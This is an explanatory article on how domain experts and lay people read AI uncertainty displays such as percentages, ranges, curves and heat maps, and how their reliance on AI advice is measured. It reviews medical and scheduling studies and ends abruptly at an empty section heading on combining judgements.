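# How Domain Expertise Changes the Way People Read and Act on AI Uncertainty in High-Stakes Decisions

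## What AI uncertainty and expertise mean, and how reliance is measured

AI uncertainty is what an artificial intelligence (AI) system reports about how likely its output is to be wrong. Software that advises on diagnoses, treatments or money often includes this information as a percentage, a range or a warning, and a person then decides what to do. That person may be a specialist, a professional from a related field or someone with no training in the subject. Researchers in medicine, psychology and human-computer interaction study how expertise affects the way people interpret the reported uncertainty and whether they act on it.

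A hospital's software might label a chest X-ray "72% probability of pneumonia". A radiologist might re-examine the cloudy patch on the lung, recognise it as an old scar and report no pneumonia. An emergency physician, who looks at X-rays every day but lacks a radiologist's training, has a feverish patient waiting and may consider 72% enough to start antibiotics. The patient, reading the result on a phone, might think 72% means that the pneumonia is certain, or that it is severe.

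Some differences in how people act on the same prediction have nothing to do with skill. Suppose the emergency physician considers a missed pneumonia nine times as bad as a needless course of antibiotics. Treating is then the better choice whenever the probability of pneumonia is above 10%. A radiologist who must write "present" or "absent", and who considers both mistakes equally bad, should switch from "absent" to "present" at 50%. If the software displayed 20%, the physician would be right to treat and the radiologist would be right to write "absent". *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) uses this idea to define the uncertainty in a prediction as the loss a person should still expect after choosing the best available action. Under this definition, the same prediction can be more uncertain for one person than for another because they have different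 decisions to make.

### The forms uncertainty takes

The 72% is an AI confidence score, a single number that the system attaches to one output. The number is ambiguous without a label. A 10% probability of pneumonia is also 90% confidence in the answer "no pneumonia", so a user who sees only "90%" cannot tell whether it is the probability of pneumonia or the confidence that there is none.

When the output is a quantity, such as days in hospital, the system can give a range ("3 to 9 days") and say how often such ranges should contain the true value. It can also give a predictive distribution, a curve showing how probable each value is under the model. The curve can show that 4 days is much likelier than 9, which the range does not show. *Balancing the Unknown* (Holstein, Böcking and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes confidence, the degree of belief that one given prediction is correct, from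 uncertainty, which covers the whole range of outcomes that might occur.

For a diagnosis, uncertainty can be shown as a set of options instead of a range, such as "pneumonia, heart failure or a collapsed lung". *Before the Clinic* (Bakumenko, Masino and Hoelscher, 2025), a set of design principles for healthcare AI, points developers to conformal prediction for this. The procedure uses past cases with known answers to decide how many options to list, so that the sets contain the right answer at a chosen rate, say 90% of the time. That rate holds across many patients who resemble the past ones, but not for each patient separately. A single option indicates fairly low uncertainty, while a list of five indicates high uncertainty.

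A system can also show only a warning ("image quality too low for a reliable result") or give no advice on some cases, which is called abstention.

### Calibration

A probability is worth acting on only if it matches how often the predicted outcome occurs. If 18 of the 25 patients whose X-rays the software scored at 72% turn out to have pneumonia, the software is calibrated at that level, since 18 is 72% of 25. If only 10 do, the true frequency is 40% and the software is overconfident. Bakumenko and colleagues point out that clinicians cannot set sensible thresholds for action on probabilities that are systematically too high or too low. The emergency physician's 10% rule above depends on a stated 10% matching the true frequency.

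Calibration is a property of groups of cases, though, so a calibrated model can still be useless. In a clinic where 30% of patients have pneumonia, a model that displays 30% for every patient is perfectly calibrated. But it lacks discrimination, the ability to give higher numbers to patients who have pneumonia than to those who don't.

### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

The 72% figure also does not show why the system is unsure. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from variability in the cases themselves. Two patients can have X-rays that look the same even though only one has pneumonia, and training the model on more X-rays will not help it tell them apart. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, for example because it was trained on few images of children.

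Holstein and colleagues illustrate the difference between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty with an aunt who sells houses in the countryside. When asked what a luxury home in the city is worth, she gives a wide price range. The range may be wide because city prices vary a lot (aleatoric) or because she has never sold a house like that one (epistemic). More past sales reduce epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty. Adding a relevant variable, such as the condition of the roof, can reduce aleatoric uncertainty, but it generally raises epistemic uncertainty because the model has more to learn from the same number of sales.

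In clinical use, Bakumenko and colleagues treat aleatoric uncertainty as a sign that the patient may need further evaluation, and epistemic uncertainty as a reason for the model to abstain.

One way to estimate the split is to train several versions of a model and compare their outputs. Suppose ten versions all give a patient 72%. For a second patient, five versions give 99% and five give 45%, which also averages 72%. A display of the average alone would look the same for both patients. The most widely used calculation separates them with entropy, a measure of how undecided a probability is, running from 0 bits for a certainty to 1 bit for a coin toss:

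epistemic = entropy of the averaged prediction − average entropy of the separate predictions

The averaged prediction has an entropy of 0.86 bits for both patients. For the first patient, each version's prediction also has an entropy of 0.86 bits, so all the uncertainty counts as aleatoric. For the second, the versions' entropies average 0.54 bits, and the remaining 0.32 bits count as epistemic uncertainty.

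Bickford Smith and colleagues show that this calculation only estimates how much uncertainty more data would remove, and that the estimate can be far off. For example, ten versions of a model trained on the same images can share a blind spot and agree with one another. Researchers have also used "epistemic" for several different mathematical quantities, some based on variance and others on entropy or on how densely the training data cover a case. The boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty can also shift. A coin toss is the textbook case of aleatoric uncertainty, but *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out that someone who knew the coin's full physical state could predict the result better than chance, which would make the same uncertainty epistemic. The two labels have a clear meaning only within a particular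 model, so anyone who puts them on a screen should be able to explain how the developers computed them.

### What studies call expertise

Domain expertise is knowledge and skill in the subject of the decision, rather than in AI or statistics. Few studies measure it directly. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies of clinicians using AI and found that the definition of an expert varied between studies and was usually based on years of experience or level of training.

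Specialty is another common stand-in for expertise. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) gave the same chest X-rays to radiologists ("task experts") and to emergency and internal medicine physicians ("non-task experts"). The non-task experts still had years of medical training that a lay user lacks.

Measured skill is how often a person gets such cases right without help. Perceived expertise is how good the person believes they are, which may be higher or lower than their measured skill. Numeracy is the ability to work with numbers and probabilities, such as seeing that 5 in 1,000 is half of one per cent. A patient who is a statistician has high numeracy but no domain expertise in radiology.

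Knowledge of AI is the least reliably measured of these, because researchers mostly ask people to rate themselves. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* grouped physicians as having advanced or basic IT skills by whether they described their own skills as "very good", and separately by whether they had more or less than 12 years in radiology. The IT measure therefore reflects perceived expertise in computing. Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, measured dermatologists' technology expertise by how much they like engaging with technology and how much control they feel over it. Those are attitudes, and a dermatologist could score high on both without knowing what calibration is.

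Using one of these measures in place of another leads to the wrong remedy. Suppose a hospital learns that its "experts", defined as staff with over 20 years in practice, ignore the software's percentages. If they are right more often than the software, nothing needs fixing. If they only believe they are, feedback on their errors might help. If they find probabilities hard to read, the hospital should change the display. The hospital cannot tell which explanation is correct from years of practice alone. Gaube and colleagues addressed part of the problem by including years of experience and self-rated AI knowledge in their statistical models alongside specialty, so that differences in either would not be mistaken for effects of specialty.

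### Judge, see the advice, judge again

Trust is a user's attitude to a system, and researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire. Reliance is what the user does with the system's advice. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, show how the two can differ with the example of a bank customer, who may distrust an adviser but still conclude that following the advice is the best option, or trust the adviser in general but reject a particular recommendation.

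Schemmer and colleagues measure reliance by comparing a person's answers before and after seeing the AI's advice. The participant looks at the case and commits to an answer, then sees the advice and answers again. They object to simply counting how often the final decision matches the AI's, because a match is weak evidence of reliance when the person may have reached the same answer alone. The two-answer design comes from older research on human advice. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes how that research casts one person as a "judge" who receives advice from an "advisor" and must decide what to do with it.

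Measuring reliance in two or more steps has become standard. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments with objective measures of appropriate reliance, and 20 of them used two or more steps. Twenty of the 22 also recruited lay people or online crowd workers, so the field developed its measures mostly with people who had no expertise in the task.

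Researchers choose how much time to leave between the first answer and the second. In most versions, the advice arrives seconds after the first answer. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images and repeated the task with AI help two weeks later. A long gap makes people less likely to cling to an answer they remember giving, but some estimates would have changed after two weeks even without AI.

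### Weight of advice

For numerical estimates the usual measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a pathologist first estimates 40% tumour cells, the AI estimates 60%, and the pathologist settles on 45%. The weight is (45 − 40) ÷ (60 − 40) = 0.25, so the pathologist moved a quarter of the way to the AI's estimate. A weight of 0 means no movement, and 1 means full adoption. A negative weight means the person moved away from the advice, and a weight above 1 means they moved past it.

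*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) explains how weight of advice adds to a measure of how close people's final estimates are to the model's. If the model's advice is 60, a pathologist who moves from 20 to 58 and another who starts and stays at 58 end up equally close to it. The first moved 95% of the way from the initial estimate to the advice and the second did not move, so their weights of advice are 0.95 and 0.

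The formula is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice, because it divides by zero, and it can give extreme values when the two are close. Someone who starts at 59, sees advice of 60 and settles on 56 gets a weight of −3, which can pull down a whole group's average. Many researchers therefore clip the values to between 0 and 1, but Rosbach and colleagues warn that this can hide how strongly people reacted. A variant divides the size of the person's change by the sum of that change and the distance between the final estimate and the advice. It always falls between 0 and 1, but it doesn't show whether the person moved toward the advice or away from it. A pathologist who goes from 40 down to 35 after seeing advice of 60 scores 0.17, which could be mistaken for mild agreement.

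The right weight to give AI advice varies from person to person. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) gives the weight as *r* ÷ (1 + *r*), where *r* is how precise the user believes the advice is relative to their own estimate. The pathologist's weight of 0.25 corresponds to treating the AI as one third as precise as the pathologist. A weight of 0.5 makes sense if the person and the AI are equally precise and make independent errors. A specialist twice as precise as the AI should give its advice a weight of about 0.33, and a novice one tenth as precise as the AI should give it about 0.91. So experts who give AI advice less weight are not necessarily being stubborn.

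### Two rates for yes-or-no decisions

With a yes-or-no question there is no distance to measure, only whether people switched and whether they should have. Schemmer and colleagues propose two rates. Relative AI reliance is how often a user who was wrong switches to correct advice. Relative self-reliance is how often a user who was right keeps that answer against wrong advice. Here is an invented physician reading 100 X-rays for pneumonia:

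| First answer | AI advice | Cases | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | 20 | 12 | 8 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 0 | 10 |

Relative AI reliance is 12 ÷ 20, or 60%, and the other 8 cases are underreliance. Relative self-reliance is 7 ÷ 10, or 70%, and the other 3 cases are overreliance. Both rates exclude the 70 cases in which the physician and the AI agreed from the start, because an unchanged answer in those cases can't show whether the physician relied on the AI or on their own judgment.

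Cruder measures give different impressions of the same physician. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) also defines an agreement fraction, the share of final answers that match the AI's, which here is 85%. This overstates the physician's dependence on the AI because it includes the 70 cases of initial agreement. The switch fraction, which counts only cases of initial disagreement, is 15 out of 30. Raees and Papangelis describe a traditional count that treats every wrong final answer after wrong advice as overreliance. It gives 13 out of 20, or 65%, although in 10 of those 13 cases the physician had made the same mistake before seeing the advice. Anyone comparing "overreliance" across studies has to check which count each study used.

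*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), which applies the two-step design to advice from chatbots, combines the rates into a single ratio. The physician followed the advice in 60% of the disagreements where it would have helped and 30% of those where it would have done harm, so the ratio is 2. A ratio of 1 would mean the physician could not tell good advice from bad.

How high the rates should be depends on the task. Schemmer and colleagues set a demanding standard, under which reliance is appropriate if the person and AI together outperform both the person alone and the AI alone. The physician was right 70 times unaided and the AI 80 times. Together they were right 79 times, so they did not meet the standard. If the physician had switched to correct advice two more times, they would have reached 81 and met it.

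Comparing experts with novices on these rates takes some care because the rates describe different sets of X-rays as well as different people. A specialist who gets 95 of the 100 X-rays right at first leaves at most five cases for computing relative AI reliance. Those cases are probably the hardest in the set, and one changed answer moves the rate by at least 20 percentage points. A novice who starts with 50 wrong answers may leave dozens of cases, many of them easy.

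## Choosing a display: how experts and lay people read probabilities, ranges and curves

A developer whose model gives a patient a 72% probability of pneumonia still has to decide how to display that result. The screen could show the percentage, a word such as "probable", a range, a curve or a coloured overlay on the X-ray. People make different mistakes with each, and years of professional training prevent fewer of those mistakes than one might expect.

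It isn't clear whether displaying uncertainty should make people follow advice more or less. Gaertig and Simmons (2023), in *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice That Is Accompanied…*, describe competing predictions in earlier research. A range around a number should make advice less persuasive if people prefer confident advisers, but more persuasive if they trust advisers who admit what they don't know. Experiments with AI advice have found both effects. McGrath, Mehta and colleagues (2020), in *When Does Uncertainty Matter?*, reported that people ended up closer to a model's predictions when they could see its uncertainty. Leffrang and Müller (2021) found that prominent displays of uncertainty made people less willing to follow a model's forecasts of how many hospital beds COVID-19 patients would occupy.

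### Percentages

A percentage takes up little space, and a professional who has a probability threshold for acting can compare the percentage with it directly. An emergency physician who treats above 10% needs nothing more, as long as the percentage is calibrated and clearly states what it is a percentage of.

In *SPICED-ACS*, Knoery, Bond and colleagues tested a percentage whose meaning was unclear. They recruited 91 clinicians who regularly read electrocardiograms (ECGs), the tracings of the heart's electrical activity, including cardiology doctors, other doctors, nurses and ambulance staff. Each clinician decided whether each of 36 tracings showed a STEMI, a type of heart attack that needs urgent treatment. Twelve did, 12 were normal and 12 had borderline changes. Most tracings came with the words "Computer certainty index for a STEMI is" and a percentage, which the researchers had generated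 at random within a low (0–20%), medium (30–60%) or high (80–100%) band.

The researchers describe this index as the computer's certainty in its diagnosis, but the on-screen wording refers to the certainty of a STEMI. If a normal tracing has an index of 8%, a clinician could take it to mean that the diagnosis is very uncertain and look again, or that a STEMI is very unlikely and move on.

Knoery and colleagues report that clinicians did better with an index than without one, with odds of a correct reading about 6% higher. Their own counts show the opposite. With an index, clinicians got 1,868 of 2,535 readings right, or 74%. Without one, they got 574 of 727 right, or 79%. If the index made no difference, a gap that large would turn up by chance about 4 times in 1,000 (p = 0.004). That is the same p-value the paper gives for its improvement, so the researchers probably reversed the direction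 of the effect. The odds ratios they report for each level of the index imply these accuracies:

| Index on the tracing | Readings | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 727 | 79% |
| Low | 815 | 81% |
| Medium | 906 | 75% |
| High | 814 | 65% |

The researchers suggest that accuracy dropped to 65% because clinicians believed a random number, but another result counts against this. Clinicians who followed the index should have been much more accurate when it happened to point the right way, and their accuracy was about the same whether it did or not (p = 0.62). The totals also imply that each clinician saw only nine tracings with a high index. If everyone saw the same nine, those tracings may have been harder to read.

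The paper reports that only cardiology doctors clearly benefited from the index. That claim comes from the same comparison as the main result, so the direction of the effect may also be wrong here. It isn't reliable evidence that specialists make better use of certainty scores.

The evidence for percentages is better among lay people. In *Combining uncertainty information with AI recommendations supports calibration with domain knowledge* (Subramanian, Canfield and colleagues, 2023), 201 online participants tried to identify 19 plants and 13 animals in photographs. They picked one of six labels for each photograph, then saw the labels ranked by an AI system and picked again. About half also saw a percentage and a coloured bar for each label, ranging from red for 0–25% to green for 76–100%.

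Participants were right 36% of the time unaided. After seeing the AI's ranking, those without percentages were right 52% of the time and those with percentages 57%. The difference came mainly from the plants, which people knew less about, and for animals it was small enough to be chance. Always picking the AI's first suggestion would have scored 59%, so the percentages may have helped mostly by getting people to follow the AI more often.

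The effect of percentages on confidence depended on how much people thought they knew. Without percentages, participants who rated their knowledge highly were more confident in their answers but hardly more accurate. With percentages, confidence was about the same at every level of self-rated knowledge. For the animal photographs, the researchers' regression implies that percentages raised confidence by about 12 points for someone who rated their knowledge 1 out of 6, made no difference at 4, and lowered it by about 8 points at 6. The pattern was similar for plants but missed the strict threshold that Subramanian and colleagues had set for counting a result as real.

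This result is useful for designers who worry about overconfident users. But it concerns perceived expertise, because the study didn't measure what participants knew, and the sample may not have included any botanists or zoologists. Participants also saw numbers, bars and colours together, so we can't tell whether a percentage alone would have had the same effect.

### Frequencies and words

A frequency gives the same information as a percentage but also makes clear which group the number refers to, as in "of 25 patients with X-rays like this one, 18 have pneumonia". It also makes it easier to avoid the common mistake of confusing how often the software detects a disease when it is present with how often a patient it flags has the disease.

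Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients have pneumonia, and software detects 90% of pneumonias but wrongly flags 10% of patients who don't have it. The software flags 45 of the patients with pneumonia and 95 of the other 950, so 45 of the 140 flagged patients, or 32%, have pneumonia. A user who reads "90% detection" beside a flagged X-ray as the patient's chance of pneumonia overestimates that chance almost threefold. Showing the counts, 45 out of 140, saves the user from calculating (0.05 × 0.9) ÷ (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1), which few people can do in their heads.

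*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Cao and colleagues on skin cancer screening that supports showing uncertainty as frequencies. People who saw the model's uncertainty this way adjusted their reliance more appropriately and were less inclined to look only for evidence that supported their first opinion. How well people worked with the AI also depended on their age and familiarity with statistics. Other comparisons of frequencies and percentages have been inconclusive, so frequencies are a reasonable default for lay users but not a proven improvement.

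In *The AI is uncertain, so am I. What now?*, Schäfer, Sipos and Müller-Birn (2025) start from familiarity with a format and pair displays of model uncertainty with guidance built around users' capabilities. Job titles are a poor indicator of those capabilities, because numeracy and domain expertise do not always go together. A hospital that offers help with numbers only to patients will leave some clinicians without help they need.

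Readers need no arithmetic when uncertainty is expressed in words. Clinicians already see this on modern ECG machines, which print "possible", "probable" or "consider" before a diagnosis. Knoery and colleagues call these terms a crude scale and note that nobody knows how they affect the reader. One reader may take "probable" to mean 60% and another 90%, and neither can compare the word with a threshold for action.

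Chatbots express uncertainty in sentences, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems…". Microsoft's design guidance, *Linguistic uncertainty expressions*, recommends this kind of hedging to reduce overreliance, but warns that such measures can backfire and advises developers to test them with the system's actual users. A long reply about food poisoning in pregnancy might contain five textbook facts and one guess about the incubation period, and a hedge at the top makes the reader doubt all six claims equally. Developers can mark the doubtful phrase instead, if the system can estimate uncertainty claim by claim.

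### Ranges and bands

A range seems a simple way to show uncertainty about a quantity, and ranges have helped lay people in some experiments. McGrath and colleagues describe a 2006 study by Roulston and colleagues in which participants played a game about salting roads before snow. Participants made more money when the forecast included error bars, and adding explicit probabilities brought no further gain. But in a 2017 study by Zhou and colleagues, ranges increased users' trust only when the users had little else to think about, which is rarely the case on a hospital ward.

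Rollwagen and colleagues tested ranges with 16 hospital staff doing a version of their own job. Twelve were ward managers or assistant ward managers who planned shifts and rated their scheduling experience at 4.8 out of 5 on average, and the other four were registered nurses. The software forecast how much care patients would need and how many staff would be absent over the next 30 days. Each participant used three versions of it. The first showed only a forecast line. The second added a shaded band around the line for the model's range of possible values, and a note explaining that a wider band meant a less certain forecast. The third also let participants compare the previous month's forecasts with what had happened.

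The researchers asked participants to pick out particular days and scored the answers from 0 to 1, deducting marks for wrong days named and right days missed. Participants averaged at least 0.94 with every version when asked which days needed action, so the band did not interfere with the main task. They did far worse at reading the band itself. With the basic band, they averaged 0.38 when asked which days had the least uncertain forecast of care demand, and 0.31 when asked which had the most uncertain forecast of absences. Even if all four nurses scored zero on these questions, the planners averaged at most 0.51 and 0.41.

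The participants' comments show that many looked for the highest or lowest point of the band instead of its widest or narrowest part. One participant chose a day as the most uncertain because the band peaked then. But a peak means the model predicts many absences, and the band can be very narrow there. The explanatory note did not eliminate this mistake. Rollwagen and colleagues point out that users in some earlier studies had understood such bands without any explanation.

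Participants were also less confident in their decisions with the band, averaging 3.94 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 5.00 without it. Some earlier studies had found that such bands helped people's confidence, and Rollwagen and colleagues suggest that their specialised users and setting may explain the difference. Lower confidence is appropriate when a forecast is uncertain, but these planners mostly could not tell which days' forecasts were more uncertain, so they could not adjust their caution to match. Confidence also had no reliable connection with how well people did the tasks. It recovered somewhat, to 4.44, in the version with last month's forecasts. But everyone used that version last, and one participant remarked on feeling more confident "by the third time", so practice may explain the recovery.

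Some participants who understood the band still didn't know how to act on it. "What do I do with the uncertainty?" one asked. Another suggested planning some spare staff on days when absences were hard to predict. This suggests showing planners the result they would otherwise have to work out from the band. Instead of a shaded area between four and eight nurses, the screen could show a 20% chance that the six nurses on the rota will be too few. Nobody has tested this wording with shift planners, but it removes the step at which most of them went wrong. Nine participants also wanted the reasons behind the forecasts, but whether to show those is a separate design decision.

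### Ranges for an average and ranges for one person

The planners were experts in scheduling, not statistics, so their trouble with a statistical graphic may not be surprising. People with more statistical training instead mistake a range that describes an average for one that describes individuals.

In a hypothetical trial of a blood pressure drug, each group has 900 patients. After three months, systolic pressure (the higher of the two numbers in a reading) averages 140 in the treated group and 145 in the untreated group. Individual patients vary widely, with a standard deviation of 15. The averages are much more certain, because the standard error of an average is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of patients, which here is 15 ÷ √900 = 0.5. The 95% ranges for the two averages are therefore about 139 to 141 and 144 to 146.

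These ranges are far apart on a chart, which makes the drug look as if it works for nearly everyone, but the range that covers 95% of treated patients runs from about 111 to 169. If someone picked one treated and one untreated patient at random, the treated patient would have the lower pressure only 59% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss, assuming pressures follow a bell curve.

Now suppose that software uses the same data to predict the pressure of a new patient on the drug. It could display "140 (139–141)" or "140 (111–169)". Both are correct, but the first range is for the group's average and the second is for a single patient. A physician who wants this patient below 150 would think success almost certain after seeing the first range, but about one patient in four will stay above 150. With 90,000 patients in the group, the first range would shrink to 139.9–140.1 and the second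 would barely change.

*An illusion of predictability in scientific results* (Zhang, Heck and colleagues, 2023) tested this confusion in three randomised experiments that showed participants the same scientific findings in different charts. When the charts showed only how precisely researchers knew the average, even highly trained experts overestimated how well treatments worked. The experiments used charts of research results, not AI predictions, but an AI display with an unlabelled range can lead readers to make the same error.

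Probabilities can mislead in the same way. Some systems display a range around a probability, such as "72% (68–76%)" for pneumonia. The narrow range means that the model's data included enough similar patients to estimate the 72% fairly precisely. It does not make the diagnosis more certain, because 28 of every 100 such patients don't have pneumonia. A clinician who finds the narrow range reassuring about the patient has confused uncertainty about the estimate with uncertainty about the diagnosis. For a decision about one person, the safest display is a labelled range for that person, such as "95 out of 100 patients like this one will be between 111 and 169".

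### Curves

A predictive distribution can show information that a range omits, such as that the outcome will probably be either high or low but not in between. McGrath and colleagues ran one of the first experiments to compare curves of different shapes among people with different levels of expertise.

In the summer of 2020, 95 people, mostly students and researchers at several universities, estimated monthly rents in Cambridge, Massachusetts. After practicing on three apartments, each participant saw the size and number of bedrooms of seven more and guessed the rent for each. They then saw a model's prediction and could change their guess. One group saw only the prediction. Each of the other four groups also saw one type of curve around it: a narrow bell curve with a standard deviation of $80, a wide one with a standard deviation of $250, a lopsided curve, or a curve with two peaks. The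 prediction was always the average of the curve.

Participants who had lived in or around Cambridge made first guesses that were closer to the model's predictions than other participants' guesses were (p = 0.03), and then changed them less (p = 0.005). The two groups' final guesses were about equally close to the predictions (p = 0.70). The smaller changes don't by themselves show that locals were more stubborn, because locals had less distance to cover. For example, if a local starts $200 from the prediction and a newcomer starts $500 from it, and both finish $100 away, the local has moved $100 and the newcomer $400. The local's weight of advice, meaning the share of the initial gap closed, would still be lower, at 0.5 against 0.8.

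The paper's better-known claim is that showing uncertainty brings people closer to the model, whatever the shape of the curve. In 2020 the evidence for this was weak. The main test, of whether the five groups differed at all in how close they ended up to the model, gave p = 0.07, just above the usual 0.05 cut-off for significance.

A later version of the paper adds 95 online participants from 2023. With all 190 people, the test across five groups gives almost the same p-value, 0.069. The researchers also compared everyone who saw a curve with everyone who did not, and final guesses were $49 closer to the model's on average among those who saw one (p = 0.004). This is better evidence than the original version had, but it is not an independent replication because half the participants are from that version. The five groups did not differ reliably in how much they changed their guesses (p =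 0.20).

The findings on expertise look the same in the later version, but they are harder to interpret. In the first sample, 67 of the 95 participants had lived in the area, compared with 69 of 190 in the combined sample, so the new recruits included about two locals and more than 90 outsiders. Comparing locals with outsiders now largely means comparing university students and researchers with online workers. Having lived in Cambridge is also a weak form of expertise, and McGrath and colleagues suggest testing estate agents instead.

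The experiment measured agreement with the model, but could not measure whether people had become more accurate. The researchers never compared the final guesses with real rents, and they paid bonuses as if the model's predictions were the true prices. They also drew the curves by hand, so the widths were not based on the model's actual errors. In one of the three practice examples, the prediction was $510 too high, which would almost never happen with a model whose errors had a standard deviation of $80.

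The width of the curve should also have affected how much people relied on the model. Someone whose own guesses have a standard deviation of $250 should give the model's prediction a weight of about 0.91 if the curve is narrow, but only 0.5 if it is wide. Participants who saw the narrow curve did make final guesses closest to the model's prediction, but those who saw the wide curve still ended closer to it than people who saw no curve. The two-peaked curve had a similar effect, even though a rent near the model's prediction was the least likely outcome between the peaks. Guessing midway between two equal peaks was sensible in this study, because the bonus rewarded a small average distance from the true rent, but it could be a bad guess for a landlord who has to advertise at one price.

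The 52 participants with a strong background in machine learning did respond to the width. Among them, those who saw the narrow curve changed their guesses the most and ended closest to the model's prediction. People with less background showed no clear pattern, and knowing the local rents didn't seem to help anyone read the curves. This fits with the shift planners' trouble with bands and suggests that knowing a subject and knowing how to read a distribution are separate skills. But only nine machine learning experts saw the narrow curve, so this is little more than a hypothesis.

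Simpler displays may serve lay users better than a full probability curve. McGrath and colleagues cite a 2016 farming game by Greis and colleagues in which players did best with a simpler display than the full distribution. They also cite a 2018 study by Fernandes and colleagues in which people deciding when to leave for a bus made the most consistent decisions with quantile dotplots. These plots replace the curve with a small number of dots, each standing for an equally likely outcome, so users can read a probability by counting. If 3 of 20 dots lie before 8:10, the bus has a 15% chance of arriving before then.

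### Heat maps on images

Some models outline a region of a scan, such as a tumour, and the outline can be more certain at one edge than at another. A single uncertainty score for the whole outline doesn't show this difference. A heat map colours the uncertain pixels, so a physician knows where to look.

Duan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis…*, built such a display for spinal infections. They ran the model 150 times on each scan, switching off random parts of the network each time, and coloured each pixel by how uncertain the combined result was. The model made more errors on scans with more uncertainty, getting 2.1% of pixels wrong in the least uncertain third of scans and 18.4% in the most uncertain third.

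Nine physicians then judged 30 of the model's outlines, half of them with the heat map and half without. Their average trust in the outlines was 3.2 out of 5 without the map and 3.8 with it, and they took about 39 seconds per case instead of 45. The increase in trust was largest among the most junior physicians:

| Rank | Trust without map | Trust with map | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents | 2.8 | 3.7 | 0.9 |
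| Attending physicians | 3.3 | 4.0 | 0.7 |
| Associate chief physicians | 3.5 | 3.9 | 0.4 |

The increase for the associate chiefs was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Each rank had three physicians, so one enthusiastic resident could account for much of the difference between ranks. Duan and colleagues treat this difference as a hypothesis for larger studies to test.

A bigger problem is that higher trust was not always the right response. The researchers chose ten good outlines, ten middling ones and ten poor ones. A heat map that worked would raise trust in the good outlines and lower it in the poor ones, but the paper reports only averages over all of them. The physicians also rated the quality of the outlines higher with the map (3.7 against 3.4), although the map did not change the outlines. Perhaps it helped them to recognise good work, or perhaps a system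 that shows its uncertainty makes a better impression. The map flagged the faulty region in four of the five cases where the model had obviously failed. Before buying such a system, a hospital would most need to know whether the physicians then trusted those four outlines less.

### Matching the display to the user

The choices below are starting points, because some have better evidence than others and almost no studies compare several displays among true experts and lay people on the same task. The decision a person has to make is a better guide than their job title. A radiologist and a patient who face the same yes-or-no question may need the same number, while a planner and a statistician may need different graphics for the same forecast.

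| User and decision | Display to start with | Sign of misreading | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician with a threshold for action | Calibrated percentage that names the outcome | Treats a low probability of disease as low confidence in the diagnosis | Weak. The counts in Knoery and colleagues contradict their headline result |
| Lay user choosing between options | Percentage with a coloured bar, or a frequency | Takes the detection rate as the chance of disease | Moderate for bars with percentages, from 201 people in Subramanian and colleagues; mixed for frequencies |
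| Professional planning from a forecast | Forecast line with the chance that the plan will fall short | Points to the peak of a band when asked where uncertainty is highest | Good reason to avoid an unexplained band, from 16 people in Rollwagen and colleagues; the alternative is untested |
| Anyone deciding about one patient | Range for individuals, labelled as such | Expects almost every patient to be close to the average | Fairly strong that experts make the error, from three experiments in Zhang and colleagues; not tested on AI displays |
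| User trained in statistics or machine learning | Full curve | Moves equally far toward narrow and wide curves | Weak, from very small groups in McGrath and colleagues |
| Physician checking an outline on a scan | Heat map of doubtful areas | Trusts poor outlines more as well as good ones | Weak, from nine physicians in Duan and colleagues, with no check on whether the extra trust was deserved |

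## Predicting how users will combine an uncertain output with their own judgement

Whichever display a developer chooses, most professionals will have their own view of the case and must combine it with the AI's. Suppose 10% of the patients who come to a clinic with a fever and a cough have pneumonia. A clinician examines one of them and puts the probability at 30%, while the AI puts it at 60%. The clinician will prescribe antibiotics if the final probability is above 50%.

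Averaging the two figures gives 45%, which means no antibiotics. But the right estimate could be 30%, 85% or something in between, depending on what the two figures are based on.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule is the standard method for updating a probability when new evidence arrives. It is easiest to use with odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. A 10% probability is odds of 1 to 9, or 0.111. The rule is then a single multiplication:

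new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more common the evidence is among patients with pneumonia than among patients without it. The clinician's examination raised the odds from 0.111 to 0.429 (30 ÷ 70), so its likelihood ratio is 3.86. The AI's 60% corresponds to odds of 1.5, so its likelihood ratio is 13.5 (1.5 ÷ 0.111).

The clinician can multiply by both ratios if the two readings are independent given the patient's true state. This means that among patients who have pneumonia, knowing the clinician's reading would not help anyone guess the AI's, and the same is true among patients who don't have it. The result is:

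0.111 × 3.86 × 13.5 = 5.8

Odds of 5.8 are a probability of about 85%, so the clinician should treat.

The answer is higher than both readings because each is well above the 10% base rate. The clinician's 30% is three times the base rate, so the examination was evidence for pneumonia, even though 30% may sound like doubt. The AI's 60% multiplies the odds more than thirteenfold. At this base rate, an output of 10% carries no information, while an output of 50% multiplies the odds by nine. A user who takes "50%" to mean that the AI has no idea therefore ignores strong evidence.

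### When both readings rest on the same evidence

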